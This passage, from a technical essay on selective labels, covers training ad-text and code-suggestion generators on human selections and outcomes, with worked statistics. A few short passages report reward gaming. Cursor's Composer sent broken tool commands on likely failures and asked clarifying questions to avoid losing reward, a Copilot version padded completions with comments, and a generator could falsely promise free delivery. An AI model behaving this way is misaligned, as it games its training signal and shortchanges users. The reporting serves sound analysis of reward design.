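A developer can use every candidate that an advertiser sees to estimate *p*, because the log records whether the advertiser selected it. The CTR, however, is known only for the selected texts. This is a case of *selective labels*, where a person's earlier decision determines which cases have an outcome. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the term, but the economist James Heckman had already studied a version of the problem in the 1970s, when he looked at how to estimate what people could earn if wages are known only for those who have jobs. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that medical researchers call a similar problem verification bias. If doctors confirm a diagnosis only in patients they already suspect have the disease, a diagnostic test can look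 more or less accurate than it is.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a small-loans company as a graduate student. If a model would have refused a loan that an officer had approved, he could check whether the borrower repaid. He had no repayment outcome to check when the model would have approved a loan that the officer had refused, because the loan was never made.

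### Which questions need the missing outcomes

Suppose advertisers see 1,000 candidates and select 300, which get an average CTR of 4%. The other 700 would have averaged 2%, a number that appears in no log. Let $s$ be 1 if an advertiser selects a candidate and 0 otherwise, and let $y$ be the CTR it gets if delivered. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[s\,y] = P(s=1)\;\mathbb{E}[y \mid s=1].$$

The left side is the expected delivered outcome, counting a rejected candidate as zero. Both factors on the right come directly from the log, so this quantity needs no correction, though answering other questions does require one.

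| Question | Calculation | Estimate | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does an average candidate deliver? | 30% × 4% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| What does an average candidate deliver? | 30% × 2.6%, the average over all candidates | 0.78% | 1.2% |
| What would the CTR be if every candidate ran? | Average of the selected texts | 4% | 2.6% |
| What would the rejected texts have got? | Average of the selected texts | 4% | 2% |

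The second row shows that a correction can do harm. A developer who carefully estimates the average CTR of all 1,000 candidates and then multiplies it by *p* ignores the advertisers' good judgement.

The last row helps show whether advertisers reject good texts. If their own texts get a CTR of 2.5%, the rejections were right on average, since the rejected candidates would have got 2%. A developer who assumed 4% for those candidates would conclude that each rejection lowered CTR by 1.5 percentage points. The expected-value formula with a fallback is easier to use, because the advertiser's own text runs after a rejection and its CTR is in the log. When she selects a candidate, the CTR of her own text is missing unless she runs both, as many of Meta's advertisers do.

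The product is exact only for the selections that produced the data. Suppose a new screen leads advertisers to select 400 of the 1,000 candidates instead of 300. With the old average of 4%, the estimate is 40% × 4%, or 1.6%. If the extra 100 texts, which advertisers used to reject, get 2%, the true figure is 1.4%. Training a generator to write more acceptable texts has the same effect, since the selected group then includes texts that advertisers would previously have rejected.

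CTR is also hard to estimate for kinds of text that advertisers rarely select. If advertisers saw 200 texts about prize draws and selected four, the CTR estimate for prize draws is based on only those four, each picked by a different advertiser for their own reasons.

### What a correction has to assume

Suppose that the 1,000 candidates are of two kinds, and that the log records which is which.

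| | Texts about a particular book | Texts about the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 500 | 500 |
| Selected | 250 | 50 |
| CTR, selected or not | 4.7% | 0.5% |

With these numbers, the 300 selected texts still average a CTR of 4%, the 700 rejected ones average 2%, and all 1,000 average 2.6%. The selected texts do better only because a larger share of them are about books, so a developer can estimate the CTR of each kind from its selected texts and apply it to the rejected texts of the same kind.

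Outcomes can be estimated from the chosen outputs alone under two conditions, which *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) uses to obtain exact estimates. First, among texts that look the same in the log, selection must be unrelated to the outcome. Second, each kind of text must have a real chance of being selected, a condition known as overlap.

Advertisers can easily break the first condition. A bookseller may know that a novelist is speaking in town next week and select the text about that novelist's book. Other texts about books would then do worse than the ones she picked, and the log would not show this. The second condition fails if every advertiser refuses a kind of text, because there are then no delivered examples to learn from. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert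 consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail even if the data include everything the decision-makers saw. They propose using the experts' consistency to fill some of the gaps. For advertising, that would mean treating a text that everyone rejects as bad, which is reasonable if they reject it for a false claim but much less so if they reject it because they expect few clicks.

A developer can also calculate a range instead of assuming a value for the missing outcomes. D'Amour explains that the width of the range depends on how many cases the person refused and the machine would accept. Suppose an automatic system would publish 400 of the candidates, and advertisers selected 250 of those, with an average CTR of 4%. If no text could plausibly get more than 6%, the other 150 average between 0 and 6%, and the CTR for all 400 is between 2.5% and 4.75%. This range doesn't overstate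 what the developer knows, but it is too wide to show whether the system would do worse than the 300 texts advertisers picked or clearly better.

### Modelling selection and outcome together

Developers of online shops dealt with this problem before developers of text generators did. A shopper sees a product, may click on it, and may then buy it, so the click corresponds to selection and the purchase to the outcome. Developers usually trained purchase models on clicked products and then applied them to every product on display. *Entire Space Multi-Task Model* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) describes an alternative developed at Alibaba. One network predicts the chance of a click, another predicts the chance of a purchase after a click, and the model multiplies the two to get the chance of both.

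Training compares the click prediction, and the product of the click and purchase predictions, with what happened. It never scores the purchase network separately. Both quantities have a true label for every item on display, because an item that nobody clicked on led to no purchase through a click. The two networks also share the part of the model that represents items and shoppers, so the purchase network can benefit from the much larger number of clicks.

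Ma and colleagues also tried training separate models for a click and for a click followed by a purchase, then dividing the second prediction by the first. Clicks are rare, so the division magnifies small errors and can give a purchase probability above 100%.

The public dataset had 84 million product displays, 3.4 million clicks and 18,000 purchases. A model's score is how often it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and guessing gives 50%. In predicting which of all displays led to both a click and a purchase, the joint model scored 65.3%, the division method 63.6% and the ordinary model 62.1%. In predicting which clicked products were bought, the joint model scored 68.6% and the ordinary model 66.0%.

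A text generator could use the same design, with selection in place of the click. The second label would be the measured CTR for a delivered text and zero for a rejected one. This design suits the proposed reward well because the model fits *p* × *v* directly.

It is less clear that the model gives the right *v* for rejected texts. Ma and colleagues write that their method eliminates the selection problem, but they could test purchase predictions only on clicked products, because nobody knows what shoppers who didn't click would have bought. The purchase network estimates what happens after a voluntary click. Applying that estimate to forced clicks requires assuming that clicks are unrelated to purchases among cases with the same model inputs, which is the first condition again. O'Brien and Liu (2021), in *An Analysis Of Entire Space Multi-Task Models For Post-Click Conversion Prediction*,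 compared several such designs on Twitter's advertisements for mobile apps and found similar gains from each, which suggests that the plentiful click data help more than the exact form of the model.

### Reweighting the selected texts

Later systems added explicit corrections to the joint model. *Large-scale Causal Approaches to Debiasing Post-click Conversion Rate Estimation with Multi-task Learning* (2019) proposes inverse-probability weighting and a doubly robust estimator. *Entire Space Counterfactual Learning for Reliable Content Recommendations* (2022) builds both into a model like Alibaba's.

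Inverse-probability weighting counts each selected text $1/p$ times, so that it stands in for similar texts that advertisers rejected. In the example, advertisers select half of the texts about books and a tenth of the texts about the shop, so the weights are 2 and 10. The estimated CTR for all candidates is

$$\frac{250 \times 2 \times 4.7\% + 50 \times 10 \times 0.5\%}{1000} = 2.6\%,$$

which is correct. If the log didn't record the kind of text, the developer would give every text a *p* of 30% and every selected text the same weight, and the estimate would be 4% again.

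The method's estimates vary widely when *p* is small. Suppose 1,000 texts all have the same selection probability *p* and the same CTR. The estimate still varies with the number of texts that advertisers select, and its typical error, as a share of the true CTR, is $\sqrt{(1-p)/(1000\,p)}$.

| *p* | Texts selected, on average | Weight of each | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 300 | 3.3 | 5% |
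| 10% | 100 | 10 | 9% |
| 1% | 10 | 100 | 31% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 1,000 | 100% |

Dividing by the sum of the weights, instead of by 1,000, removes this source of error. But real texts differ, so an estimate based on ten of them will still be poor. Mistakes in *p* also matter more when *p* is small. Estimating 0.5% when the truth is 1% doubles the weight, while an error of the same size near 50% changes it by about 1%. Developers often cap the weights, at 20 for example, which makes the estimate steadier but leaves the rarest kinds of text underrepresented.

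Dividing by *p* when training the outcome model makes rarely selected texts count for more as the model learns about CTR, while multiplying by *p* in the reward reduces the reward for writing such texts. A developer who needs only *p* × *v* can skip the division, and may do better without it, because an unweighted model fits best on the texts that advertisers select.

A doubly robust estimate starts from an outcome model's prediction for every candidate and uses the selected texts to correct it. If $\hat m_i$ is the predicted CTR of candidate $i$ and $\hat p_i$ its estimated selection probability, the estimate is

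$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat m_i + \frac{s_i}{\hat p_i}\,(y_i - \hat m_i)\right].$$

For a rejected candidate, the second term is zero. If the outcome model wrongly predicts 4% for every text but the selection probabilities are right, the 250 selected texts about books are each 0.7 points above the prediction and count twice, while the 50 about the shop are each 3.5 points below it and count ten times. The average correction is −1.4 points, so the estimate falls to 2.6%. If the outcome model is right and the probabilities are wrong, the errors $y_i - \hat m_i$ average zero within each kind of text, and the estimate is again 2.6%. If both are wrong, with a predicted outcome of 4% and a selection probability of 30% for every text, the estimate stays at 4%.

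The developer can get a correct estimate if either the selection probabilities or the outcome predictions are accurate. The estimate also tends to vary less, because the large weights multiply prediction errors, which are usually smaller than the outcomes. However, it needs the same two conditions as simple weighting, and neither method can recover what the bookseller knows about the visiting novelist.

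*On Predicting Post-Click Conversion Rate via Counterfactual Inference* (2025) also trains on artificial purchase labels for products that nobody clicked on. This gives the model more examples but no new observations, so the result depends on whether the labeling method was right.

### Using differences between choosers

If choosers act on information that the log lacks, differences in how strict they are can help a developer evaluate a model. Lakkaraju and colleagues propose a method called contraction. Suppose two support agents each see 100 drafts from the same random stream of cases, and one approves 60 while the other approves 30. Outcomes are known only for approved drafts, so the developer takes the lenient agent's 60 and removes the 30 that the model scores lowest. If the remaining 30 have better outcomes than the strict agent's 30, the model is better than the strict agent at deciding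 what else to reject.

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) treats the decision-maker as an instrumental variable, something that affects whether a case is selected but not how it would turn out. The paper concludes that the conditions for an exact answer are too strong to expect in practice. In advertising, a simpler obstacle is that each advertiser judges texts for their own business, so a strict bookseller and a lenient plumber haven't seen comparable candidates.

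The order of the boxes on the screen could serve instead, if the tool randomises it. A text in the first box is more likely to be selected, but a Facebook user never learns which box it came from. Suppose advertisers select 500 of 1,000 candidates shown in the first box, with an average CTR of 3.4%, and 200 of 1,000 similar candidates in the third box, with an average of 4%. If any text good enough to be selected from the third box would also be selected from the first, the better position brought in 300 extra texts. Their average CTR must be

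$$\frac{500 \times 3.4\% - 200 \times 4\%}{300} = 3\%.$$

These are texts that advertisers reject in the third box, and they would have outperformed an advertiser's own 2.5% text. The calculation works even if advertisers know things the log doesn't record. It gives no information about the 500 candidates that advertisers reject even in the first box.

### Delivering outputs at random

Random delivery avoids most of these assumptions, because chance decides which outputs get an outcome. *AgenticGen* (Bu, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes how ByteDance, which owns TikTok, uses it to train a system that makes advertising videos. The system chooses an editing strategy, writes a detailed plan, and passes it to video tools. It makes 12 videos for each product. ByteDance reserves part of its traffic for these videos and shows them to users at random, bypassing the ranking stages that would normally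 favour some over others. A video counts only once it has at least 1,000 impressions.

Within each group of 12, the researchers marked the video with the highest CTR as the winner and the one with the lowest as the loser. They collected a million such pairs in a month. A reward model trained on them picked the winner in 60.9% of pairs held out for testing. Predicting an absolute label for each video gave 52.9%.

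Random delivery removes bias, but chance still affects the measured CTRs. If all 12 videos had a true CTR of 3%, the luckiest would typically show about 3.9% after 1,000 impressions each, and the unluckiest about 2.1%. Some winners in the training data must therefore be no better than the losers. Bu and colleagues attribute part of the remaining error to the model lacking information about individual users.

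They also trained a separate reward model to detect clickbait and defects such as visual glitches, because a video can have either and still get clicks. Advertising experts at the company wrote the quality standards. Three people judged each pair of videos, and the researchers kept the 10,000 pairs on which all three agreed. The resulting model matched human judgements in 69.5% of test pairs but matched the click results in only 53.3%, so quality by these standards has little to do with CTR.

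Training on the click reward alone produced videos that beat the starting system's in 61.0% of comparisons scored by the click model and 51.7% of those scored by the quality model. A mixed reward with 60% of the weight on clicks gave 60.5% and 55.9%, so the quality result improved with very little loss in the click result. The same models supplied the rewards and the scores, which probably inflated both results. In a live test, the fully trained system had a click-through rate 2.7% higher than the version that had only learned to imitate examples.

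Bu and colleagues don't describe a step where an advertiser approves a video. For a tool like Meta's, showing rejected texts at random would mean publishing texts that a business had refused to run, some of them false. A platform could instead ask advertisers to reject only the texts they find unacceptable, then randomise delivery among the rest. Outcomes would then be missing only for texts that shouldn't run.

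Testing rejected texts need not lose many clicks. Suppose advertisers agree to run 50 randomly chosen texts out of the 700 they passed over, with 1,000 showings each. At a CTR of 2%, these get 1,000 clicks, which is 250 fewer than the advertisers' own texts would get at 2.5%. If the texts' CTRs typically differ by about a percentage point, the estimate of their average CTR will be accurate to within roughly 0.15 points. That is accurate enough for the developer to learn that the rejected texts get about 2% and not 4%.

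### How far to trust a predicted outcome

Even with randomised data, a learned outcome model can rank individual texts poorly. Lee and colleagues ran an experiment at Meta with 5.1 million people, measuring the share of recipients who opened a promotional email. The text ranked first by the model finished 43rd of 50, and the best-performing text was 19th on the model's list. Six texts beat the best human-written one. None of the six were in the model's top ten, but five were in its top 30.

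Lee and colleagues conclude that people should use such a model to help fill a shortlist for a live test, not to choose the winner. That is good advice, but the shortlist result is weaker evidence of the model's skill than it looks, because 30 texts drawn at random from the 50 would include at least five of the six about 22% of the time.

The experiment also has selective labels, because the ranker had already helped to choose the machine-written texts and people had reviewed them. A ranker that separates good texts from bad ones could still fail to order the remaining good ones correctly. All six winners were refined with the ranker's help, which is encouraging, but the experiment included no machine-written texts produced without it.

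The ranker also became less reliable as the generator optimized texts against it for more rounds. In a separate offline test, the researchers refined texts for one, two and three rounds and scored them with a second ranker, trained on different experiments. The average gain over the original texts was 0.36 points after one round, 0.22 after two and 0.16 after three. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this means a refined text's chance of beating the original fell from about 59% after one round to 54% after three. The ranker used to guide the refinement still gave the third-round texts a gain of 0.28.

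The reward model that Jiang and colleagues trained was also limited because it learned only from hand-written texts that advertisers had chosen to run. Few booksellers would write "free delivery" if they charged for it, so this promise was probably true most of the time in the training data. The model could learn that such promises attract clicks from data that contained few false ones. A generator can promise free delivery when the bookseller charges for it, and the reward model would score that promise as if a bookseller had written it.

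The minimum of 2,000 showings also makes texts that Facebook's delivery system dropped quickly less likely to be in the data. Jiang and colleagues suggest adding results from machine-written advertisements in later rounds of training. This would help with the difference in style, but only for machine-written texts that advertisers select.

A weak outcome model can also make training on *p* × *v* almost the same as training on approval alone. If the model can barely distinguish between texts, its calibrated predictions, *v*, will all be close to the average. Suppose *v* runs from 2.9% to 3.1% while *p* runs from 10% to 60%. Going from the lowest *v* to the highest then raises the reward by only 7%, while going from the lowest *p* to the highest multiplies it by six.

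## Putting the weight into training and what deployed systems report

Once a developer has chosen a formula and estimated *p* and *v*, selection can affect which text wins a training pair, what score a new text gets, which examples stay in the training data, or how much each example counts. The deployed systems described below mostly filter examples, weight them, or use acceptance itself as the reward.

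### Four places for the weight

To use selection when labelling pairs, a developer would:

1. Take two texts written for the same advertisement and estimate *p* and *v* for each.
2. Mark the text with the larger gain, *p*(*v* − *v0*), as the winner.
3. Train a reward model on the labelled pairs.
4. Train the generator to raise the reward model's score.

Selection then matters only where it reverses a label. Candidates A to D from the earlier example form six pairs, and the gain formula changes the winner of only one, C against B. The plain product *p* × *v* reverses four and leaves C and D tied, so the choice of formula matters a lot here. The developer could also skip the reward model and train the generator directly on the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the winner of each pair more probable relative to the loser. In both cases, the labels reflect the estimates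 of *p* at the time of labeling. If advertisers' tastes change, the developer has to relabel the pairs and train again.

Selection can instead enter as a second model, when the generator's new texts get their scores:

1. Train a selection model and an outcome model, and keep both fixed.
2. Have the generator write several texts for an advertisement.
3. Score each text with both models and combine the results with the chosen formula.
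4. Make high-scoring texts more probable, subject to the drift penalty, and repeat.

Using the product of the two models' estimates as the reward keeps the size of each difference, which a label discards, and the developer can change the formula without relabelling anything. But the generator can exploit mistakes in both models, and multiplication compounds them. If both estimates for a text are 20% too high, their product is 44% too high.

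A filter is the simplest option, and it doesn't need an estimate of *p*:

1. Show people the generator's texts and record which ones they select.
2. Discard the texts they didn't select.
3. Train the generator to imitate the rest.

If the generator writes text $y$ with probability $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ and people select it with probability $p(x,y)$, its share of the selected texts is

$$\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,p(x,y)}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y' \mid x)\,p(x,y')}.$$

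A generator that imitates those texts perfectly will write them in the same proportions. Training on $\log p$ with a drift penalty of strength 1 gives the same result. If the generator is equally likely to write A, B or C at first, the filter changes their shares to 50%, 17% and 33%. A second round changes them to 64%, 7% and 29%. B loses the most share even though it has the highest CTR of the three, because the filter uses no information about clicks.

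Filtering also removes evidence of failure. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe an example in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding agent, Composer, on users' responses. The developers originally discarded examples in which the agent sent an invalid command to one of its tools. The agent learned to send broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because it was not penalized for those failures. Counting the broken commands as negative examples fixed the problem. A developer of advertising tools who discarded every slate without a selection would create a similar problem, because slates bad enough to make the bookseller close the page would never count against the generator.

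The last option is to keep all the examples with a known result and weight them:

1. Label each delivered text by its result, for example as clicked or unclicked.
2. Calculate a weight for each text.
3. Multiply each text's loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, by its weight.
4. Adjust the generator to reduce the total.

A developer can combine weights with a filter. If the developer keeps only selected texts and weights each one by its CTR, the shares of A, B and C become 41%, 23% and 36%. Training on $\log p + \log v$ with a drift penalty of 1 gives the same shares, so in this simple case filtering by selection and weighting by CTR reproduces the proposed product. The method needs enough selections to cover the kinds of text the generator might write, and it can't score texts that nobody has seen.

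### Value weights and evidence weights

The effect of multiplying by *p* depends on what the developer multiplies. Used as a *value weight*, *p* changes how good an outcome is considered to be, while as an *evidence weight* it changes only how much an example counts.

Suppose Facebook shows one text to a person who clicks and another text to a person who doesn't. For the value weight, a click is worth 1 and no click is worth 0. For the evidence weight, a click labels the text "good" and no click labels it "bad", and training makes good texts more probable and bad texts less probable. The table gives the result for a low and a high *p*.

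| Text | *p* | Reward with a value weight | Push with an evidence weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 upward |
| Clicked | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 upward |
| Unclicked | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 downward |
| Unclicked | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 downward |

The two kinds of weight look the same for the clicked text. For the unclicked text, a high evidence weight pushes the generator away four times as hard as a low one, but the value weight makes no difference because *p* times zero is zero.

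Most reinforcement learning algorithms also subtract an average reward, so texts below the average become less probable. The four rewards in the table average 0.25. After subtraction, both unclicked texts still have the same reward, −0.25, regardless of *p*. The clicked texts have −0.05 and +0.55, so a text that got a click can become slightly less probable if advertisers rarely select texts like it.

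A developer who confused the two could train a generator to avoid the wrong texts. If *p* multiplies the loss of examples labelled good or bad, the unclicked texts that the generator learns to avoid most strongly are the ones advertisers like. Doing this to a small degree makes sense, because an unclicked text that advertisers often select displaces their own text more often, but the gain formula already accounts for this displacement. With a fallback CTR of 2.5%, an unclicked view counts as −0.02 if *p* is 0.8 and −0.005 if *p* is 0.2, which is tiny compared with the value of a click.

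An evidence weight is more suitable for facts about how reliable a record is, such as how many times Facebook showed the text.

### Airbnb's filter on adopted replies

The closest published test of selection as a filter comes from the Airbnb trial, in which support agents recorded which of two suggested replies was better and whether they adopted either one. An agent can prefer one reply to the other and still send neither, so adoption provides the additional information that a reply was good enough to send to a customer.

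Zhao and colleagues trained one version of the model on pairs where the agent rated one reply "better" or "significantly better" than the other, leaving out slight preferences. For another version, they also required the agent to have adopted the reply.

| Training data | Helpfulness | Citation score |
|---|---|---|
| None added (baseline) | 0.694 | 0.123 |
| Clear preferences | 0.766 | 0.109 |
| Clear preferences, adopted replies only | 0.718 | 0.137 |

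Using preferences alone raised helpfulness by about 10% and lowered the citation score by about 11%. Adding the filter raised the citation score to 11% above the baseline but cut the gain in helpfulness by about two-thirds, to 3.5%.

The citation score is the number of documents that both the model and a person cited, divided by the number that either cited. If the model cites documents *a* and *b* and the person cites *a*, *c* and *d*, they share one of four, for a score of 0.25. All three scores in the table are low, though a document that the person didn't cite isn't necessarily wrong.

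The trade-off may arise because agents judge a reply more strictly when they are about to send it. A friendly, complete-sounding reply can win a comparison even if it relies on the wrong policy, but an agent who notices the mistake won't use it. This would fit the evidence that support operators have information the model lacks.

However, the filter also reduces the amount of training data, and Zhao and colleagues don't say by how much. A model trained on fewer preference pairs should move less from the baseline, which could explain some of the lost helpfulness but not a citation score above the baseline. To separate the effects, they would have to train another version on a random subset of the same size.

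The benefit for citations may also not be specific to adoption, and any sensible filter that removes careless examples might help the model cite better documents. In another experiment, a language model removed examples that ignored instructions or conflicted with what the agent did. This removed 34.5% of the examples for the reply-writing model and raised the citation score from 0.112 to 0.131, with almost no change in helpfulness.

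The helpfulness score combines the rating of a model trained on human preferences with answers from GPT-4, a general language model, to seven yes-or-no questions. Each agreed with experts about 80% of the time. A model trained on preferences naturally does well when another model trained on preferences scores it, so the table may exaggerate what the filter lost. The table also gives no sample sizes or margins of error, so differences of one or two hundredths could be chance.

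Agents adopted suggestions 4.5% more often after Airbnb installed the fully retrained system, but that system had also learned to find better documents, so the figure doesn't isolate the filter's effect. None of these measures shows whether customers got their problems solved. The experiment is good evidence that a model learns different things from selections than from preferences. It doesn't test selection multiplied by an outcome, because the reward didn't include an outcome.

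### A ranking model in the chooser's place

OPPO, a Chinese phone maker, uses software to select the questions and requests that its Xiaobu Assistant suggests when someone opens it. A language model writes five suggestions at a time, and other software filters and ranks them, then displays at most three. The user may click on one. Nobody sees a suggestion that fails the ranking, just as nobody sees a text that the bookseller rejects. But the bookseller has a stake in the result and private knowledge of a shop, which the ranking model lacks.

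In *InitGen*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) train the generator on complete sets of five suggestions. They label a set desirable if the user clicked on any displayed suggestion and undesirable if the user clicked on none, and they leave out sets from which the software displayed nothing. They label whole sets because the model writes the five suggestions together, and because an unclicked suggestion may simply have appeared beside a better one.

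The training method is Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from separate good and bad examples instead of pairs. Let $h$ be the logarithm of how much more probable an output has become since training started, and $z$ an estimate of the average drift from the starting model. In its basic form, the loss is

$$1 - \sigma\big(\beta(h - z)\big) \ \text{ for a desirable output}, \qquad 1 - \sigma\big(\beta(z - h)\big) \ \text{ for an undesirable one}.$$

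Training lowers the loss by making desirable outputs more probable and undesirable ones less probable. At the start, $h$ and $z$ are both zero, so the upward and downward pushes are equally strong.

Shi and colleagues multiply each set's loss by a weight $w$:

$$w = \sqrt{w_u\,w_r}, \qquad w_u = \sigma(\mathrm{CTR}_{\mathrm{avg}} - \mathrm{CTR}_{\mathrm{group}}) + 0.5, \qquad w_r = \bar{s} + 0.5.$$

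The activity weight $w_u$ reduces the influence of very active users, who click more often and would otherwise dominate the data. It compares the CTR of the user's group with the overall CTR, both in per cent. The ranking weight $w_r$ depends on $\bar{s}$, the average ranking score of the displayed suggestions on a scale from 0 to 1. (The 0.5 in $w_r$ is the researchers' example for that scale.)

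Suppose the overall CTR is 1.06% and a group's CTR is 0.78%, rates that appear in one of their comparisons. Then $w_u$ is $\sigma(0.28) + 0.5$, or about 1.07. If the average ranking score is 0.8, $w_r$ is 1.3, and the final weight is

$$w = \sqrt{1.07 \times 1.3} \approx 1.18.$$

If the user clicked, this set pulls the generator toward similar suggestions 18% more strongly than a set with a weight of 1 would, and if not, it pushes the generator away 18% more strongly. With a ranking score of 0.2, the weight would be 0.87 whether or not the user clicked. The weight is an evidence weight, and Shi and colleagues stress that they never use the ranking score as a reward.

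The units matter here too. If the developer entered the same rates as fractions, 0.0106 and 0.0078, $w_u$ would be 1.0007 and the activity weight would have almost no effect.

It isn't obvious why a high ranking score should make a click more reliable. A click on a set that the ranking model rated poorly could be more informative, since it reveals something the model missed. The main argument for the weight is a randomized test in which adding $w_r$ to a version that already had $w_u$ raised CTR by 19.6%.

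| Component added | Change in CTR from the previous version |
|---|---|
| Location and user profile | +11.6% |
| Activity weight | +5.7% |
| Ranking weight | +19.6% |
| Daily updates with recent data | +20.1% |

OPPO tested the components one after another, each for at least a week, so the users and news differed between tests. The researchers don't report margins of error for these gains. The four gains compound to about 69%, which matches the rise in CTR from 0.95% to 1.61% when they tested the complete system against the original over a single period. This suggests that testing in separate periods didn't distort the total, but part of one component's effect could still have been attributed to another. The ranking weight might also have helped less without the activity weight already in place.

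In the complete test, the number of displayed suggestions also rose by 17.9% and clicks doubled. Adding the ranking weight alone increased the number displayed by 9.7% to 28.2% on every day of its test, although the objective did not reward display. Shi and colleagues attribute this to better suggestions, which is reasonable because CTR rose at the same time.

The weight could also have taught the generator what the ranking model scores highly. If clicked sets tend to have higher ranking scores than unclicked ones, training with $w_r$ emphasizes highly ranked successes most, and the generator may copy whatever made them rank well. An evidence weight can apparently increase selection even when selection isn't a goal. A developer of a tool for advertisers should therefore measure selection even if *p* affects only how much each example counts.

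Shi and colleagues also found that the balance of clicked and unclicked examples affected stability. Most sets got no clicks, and training on the natural mixture produced incoherent text in both Chinese and English, some of which ran to the length limit. They fixed this by keeping every clicked set and an equal number of unclicked ones. DPO on individual suggestions caused similar failures. Their model has only 1.5 billion parameters, and a larger one might have coped better. Advertisers also reject more texts than they select, so a developer who trains on rejections may need to keep only as many rejections as selections.

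### Acceptance as a reward for code suggestions

A developer with enough live data doesn't need to estimate *p*, because training can use each person's actual decision. Cursor does this for Tab, which predicts a programmer's next change and suggests it. The programmer accepts it by pressing the tab key.

Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, showing the suggestion earns on average

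$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1 - p) = p - 0.25.$$

The average reward is positive only if *p* is above 25%, so a model that maximizes the reward will show a suggestion above that threshold and nothing below it. The same method works for any threshold $t$ if an acceptance earns $1 - t$ and a rejection earns $-t$, which makes the average $p - t$. The model never has to output a probability, though it presumably learns something equivalent.

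In this example, every accepted suggestion has the same value. To include the value $v$ of the outcome, the developer could give an accepted suggestion a reward of $v - t$ instead of $1 - t$. The average reward would then be $pv - t$, which is the proposed product minus a penalty for using the programmer's attention. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and depends partly on the suggestion's size, which might be a rough measure of its value.

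Training repeatedly shows suggestions, observes the reward and adjusts the model. The adjustment follows

$$\nabla_\phi J = \mathbb{E}\big[\,R(x,y)\,\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(y \mid x)\,\big],$$

where $J$ is the average reward, $R$ is the reward for one suggestion, and the gradient $\nabla_\phi$ gives the direction in which to change the model's parameters. Each suggestion becomes more probable if its reward was positive and less probable if it was negative. A single decision says little about *p*, but over many decisions the average is correct, even if nobody has ever modelled what programmers like.

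The average is correct only if the suggestions come from the current version of the model, so after each update Cursor has to release the new version to users and collect fresh decisions, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, although many of them don't lead to a suggestion. In Meta's ten-week test, advertisers created about 9,000 variations a day across both groups, and measuring a CTR takes much longer than recording a keystroke. An advertising tool would probably have to rely on an estimated *p* between updates.

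Jain reports that the new model makes 21% fewer suggestions and has a 28% higher acceptance rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before but rejected fewer. If the old acceptance rate had been 30%, programmers would have accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions and rejected 70. With the new model they would see 79, accept about 30 and reject about 49. That is a benefit if rejected suggestions break people's concentration. But these are the company's own figures, without details of the comparison, and they don't measure the quality of the accepted code.

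The same post mentions a simpler approach that an outside programmer found in GitHub Copilot in 2022. A small model used 11 facts about the situation, such as the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion, and hid suggestions that scored below 15%. Jain thinks the score was an estimated chance of acceptance, but GitHub had not confirmed this. Such a filter can hide a poor suggestion, whereas training on acceptance can also change what the model writes.

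In later work on Composer, Cursor rewarded responses that give more information about the result. Jackson and colleagues report that the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and that users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often. The rewards needed some fixes. At one point, the agent learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Any reward that gives zero for doing nothing and a penalty for failure can have this effect if the penalty is too large.

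### Retained code at GitHub

GitHub's reports on Copilot show a similar move from acceptance toward results. *Smarter, more efficient coding* (2023) presented a 6% relative increase in the acceptance rate as a main benefit of a new model and better filtering. The later *The road to better completions* explains that GitHub originally aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate, which could favour many short, simple suggestions. The company now also tries to increase how many characters programmers accept and then keep.

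This measure has the same form as the proposed reward. The average number of retained characters per suggestion is the chance of acceptance multiplied by the number of characters that remain after an acceptance:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{retained characters}] = p \times \mathbb{E}[\text{retained characters} \mid \text{accepted}].$$

GitHub reports 20% more accepted and retained characters and a 12% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are per suggestion, programmers kept about 7% more characters from each suggestion they accepted (1.20 / 1.12 ≈ 1.07), so most of the improvement came from more frequent acceptance. Retention is an imperfect measure, because code that stays in a program can contain mistakes.

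GitHub tests finished models on users and uses this measure to decide which one to release, but it doesn't describe the measure as the training reward. Its reinforcement learning rewards code that is valid, matches the project's style, fits the task, and saves the programmer work. An early version earned reward by writing longer completions with too many comments, so the developers added a penalty for unnecessary comments.

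GitHub follows the same pattern for another Copilot model, one that suggests the next edit to existing code. During training, a large reasoning model grades the suggestions, partly on how easy the displayed change is to read. Live tests then compare how often programmers accept and hide suggestions. The table shows three releases in 2025, each compared with the version then in use. The last column is the product of the changes in suggestions shown and acceptance rate.

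| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Hide rate | Total accepted (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | −17.5% | +30% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | −20.0% | 0% |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −25.6% | −4% |

The acceptance rate rose most in November, yet programmers accepted slightly fewer suggestions in total. GitHub wanted the November model to interrupt people less, after complaints that earlier versions were too eager, so the lower total isn't necessarily a failure. Over the summer, the developers had tested nearly thirty candidate models, and none was good enough to replace the May version. Choosing among finished models is slower than training on acceptance, but it prevents the model from adjusting its suggestions to individual users' approval during training.

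### Signals from chat users at Meta

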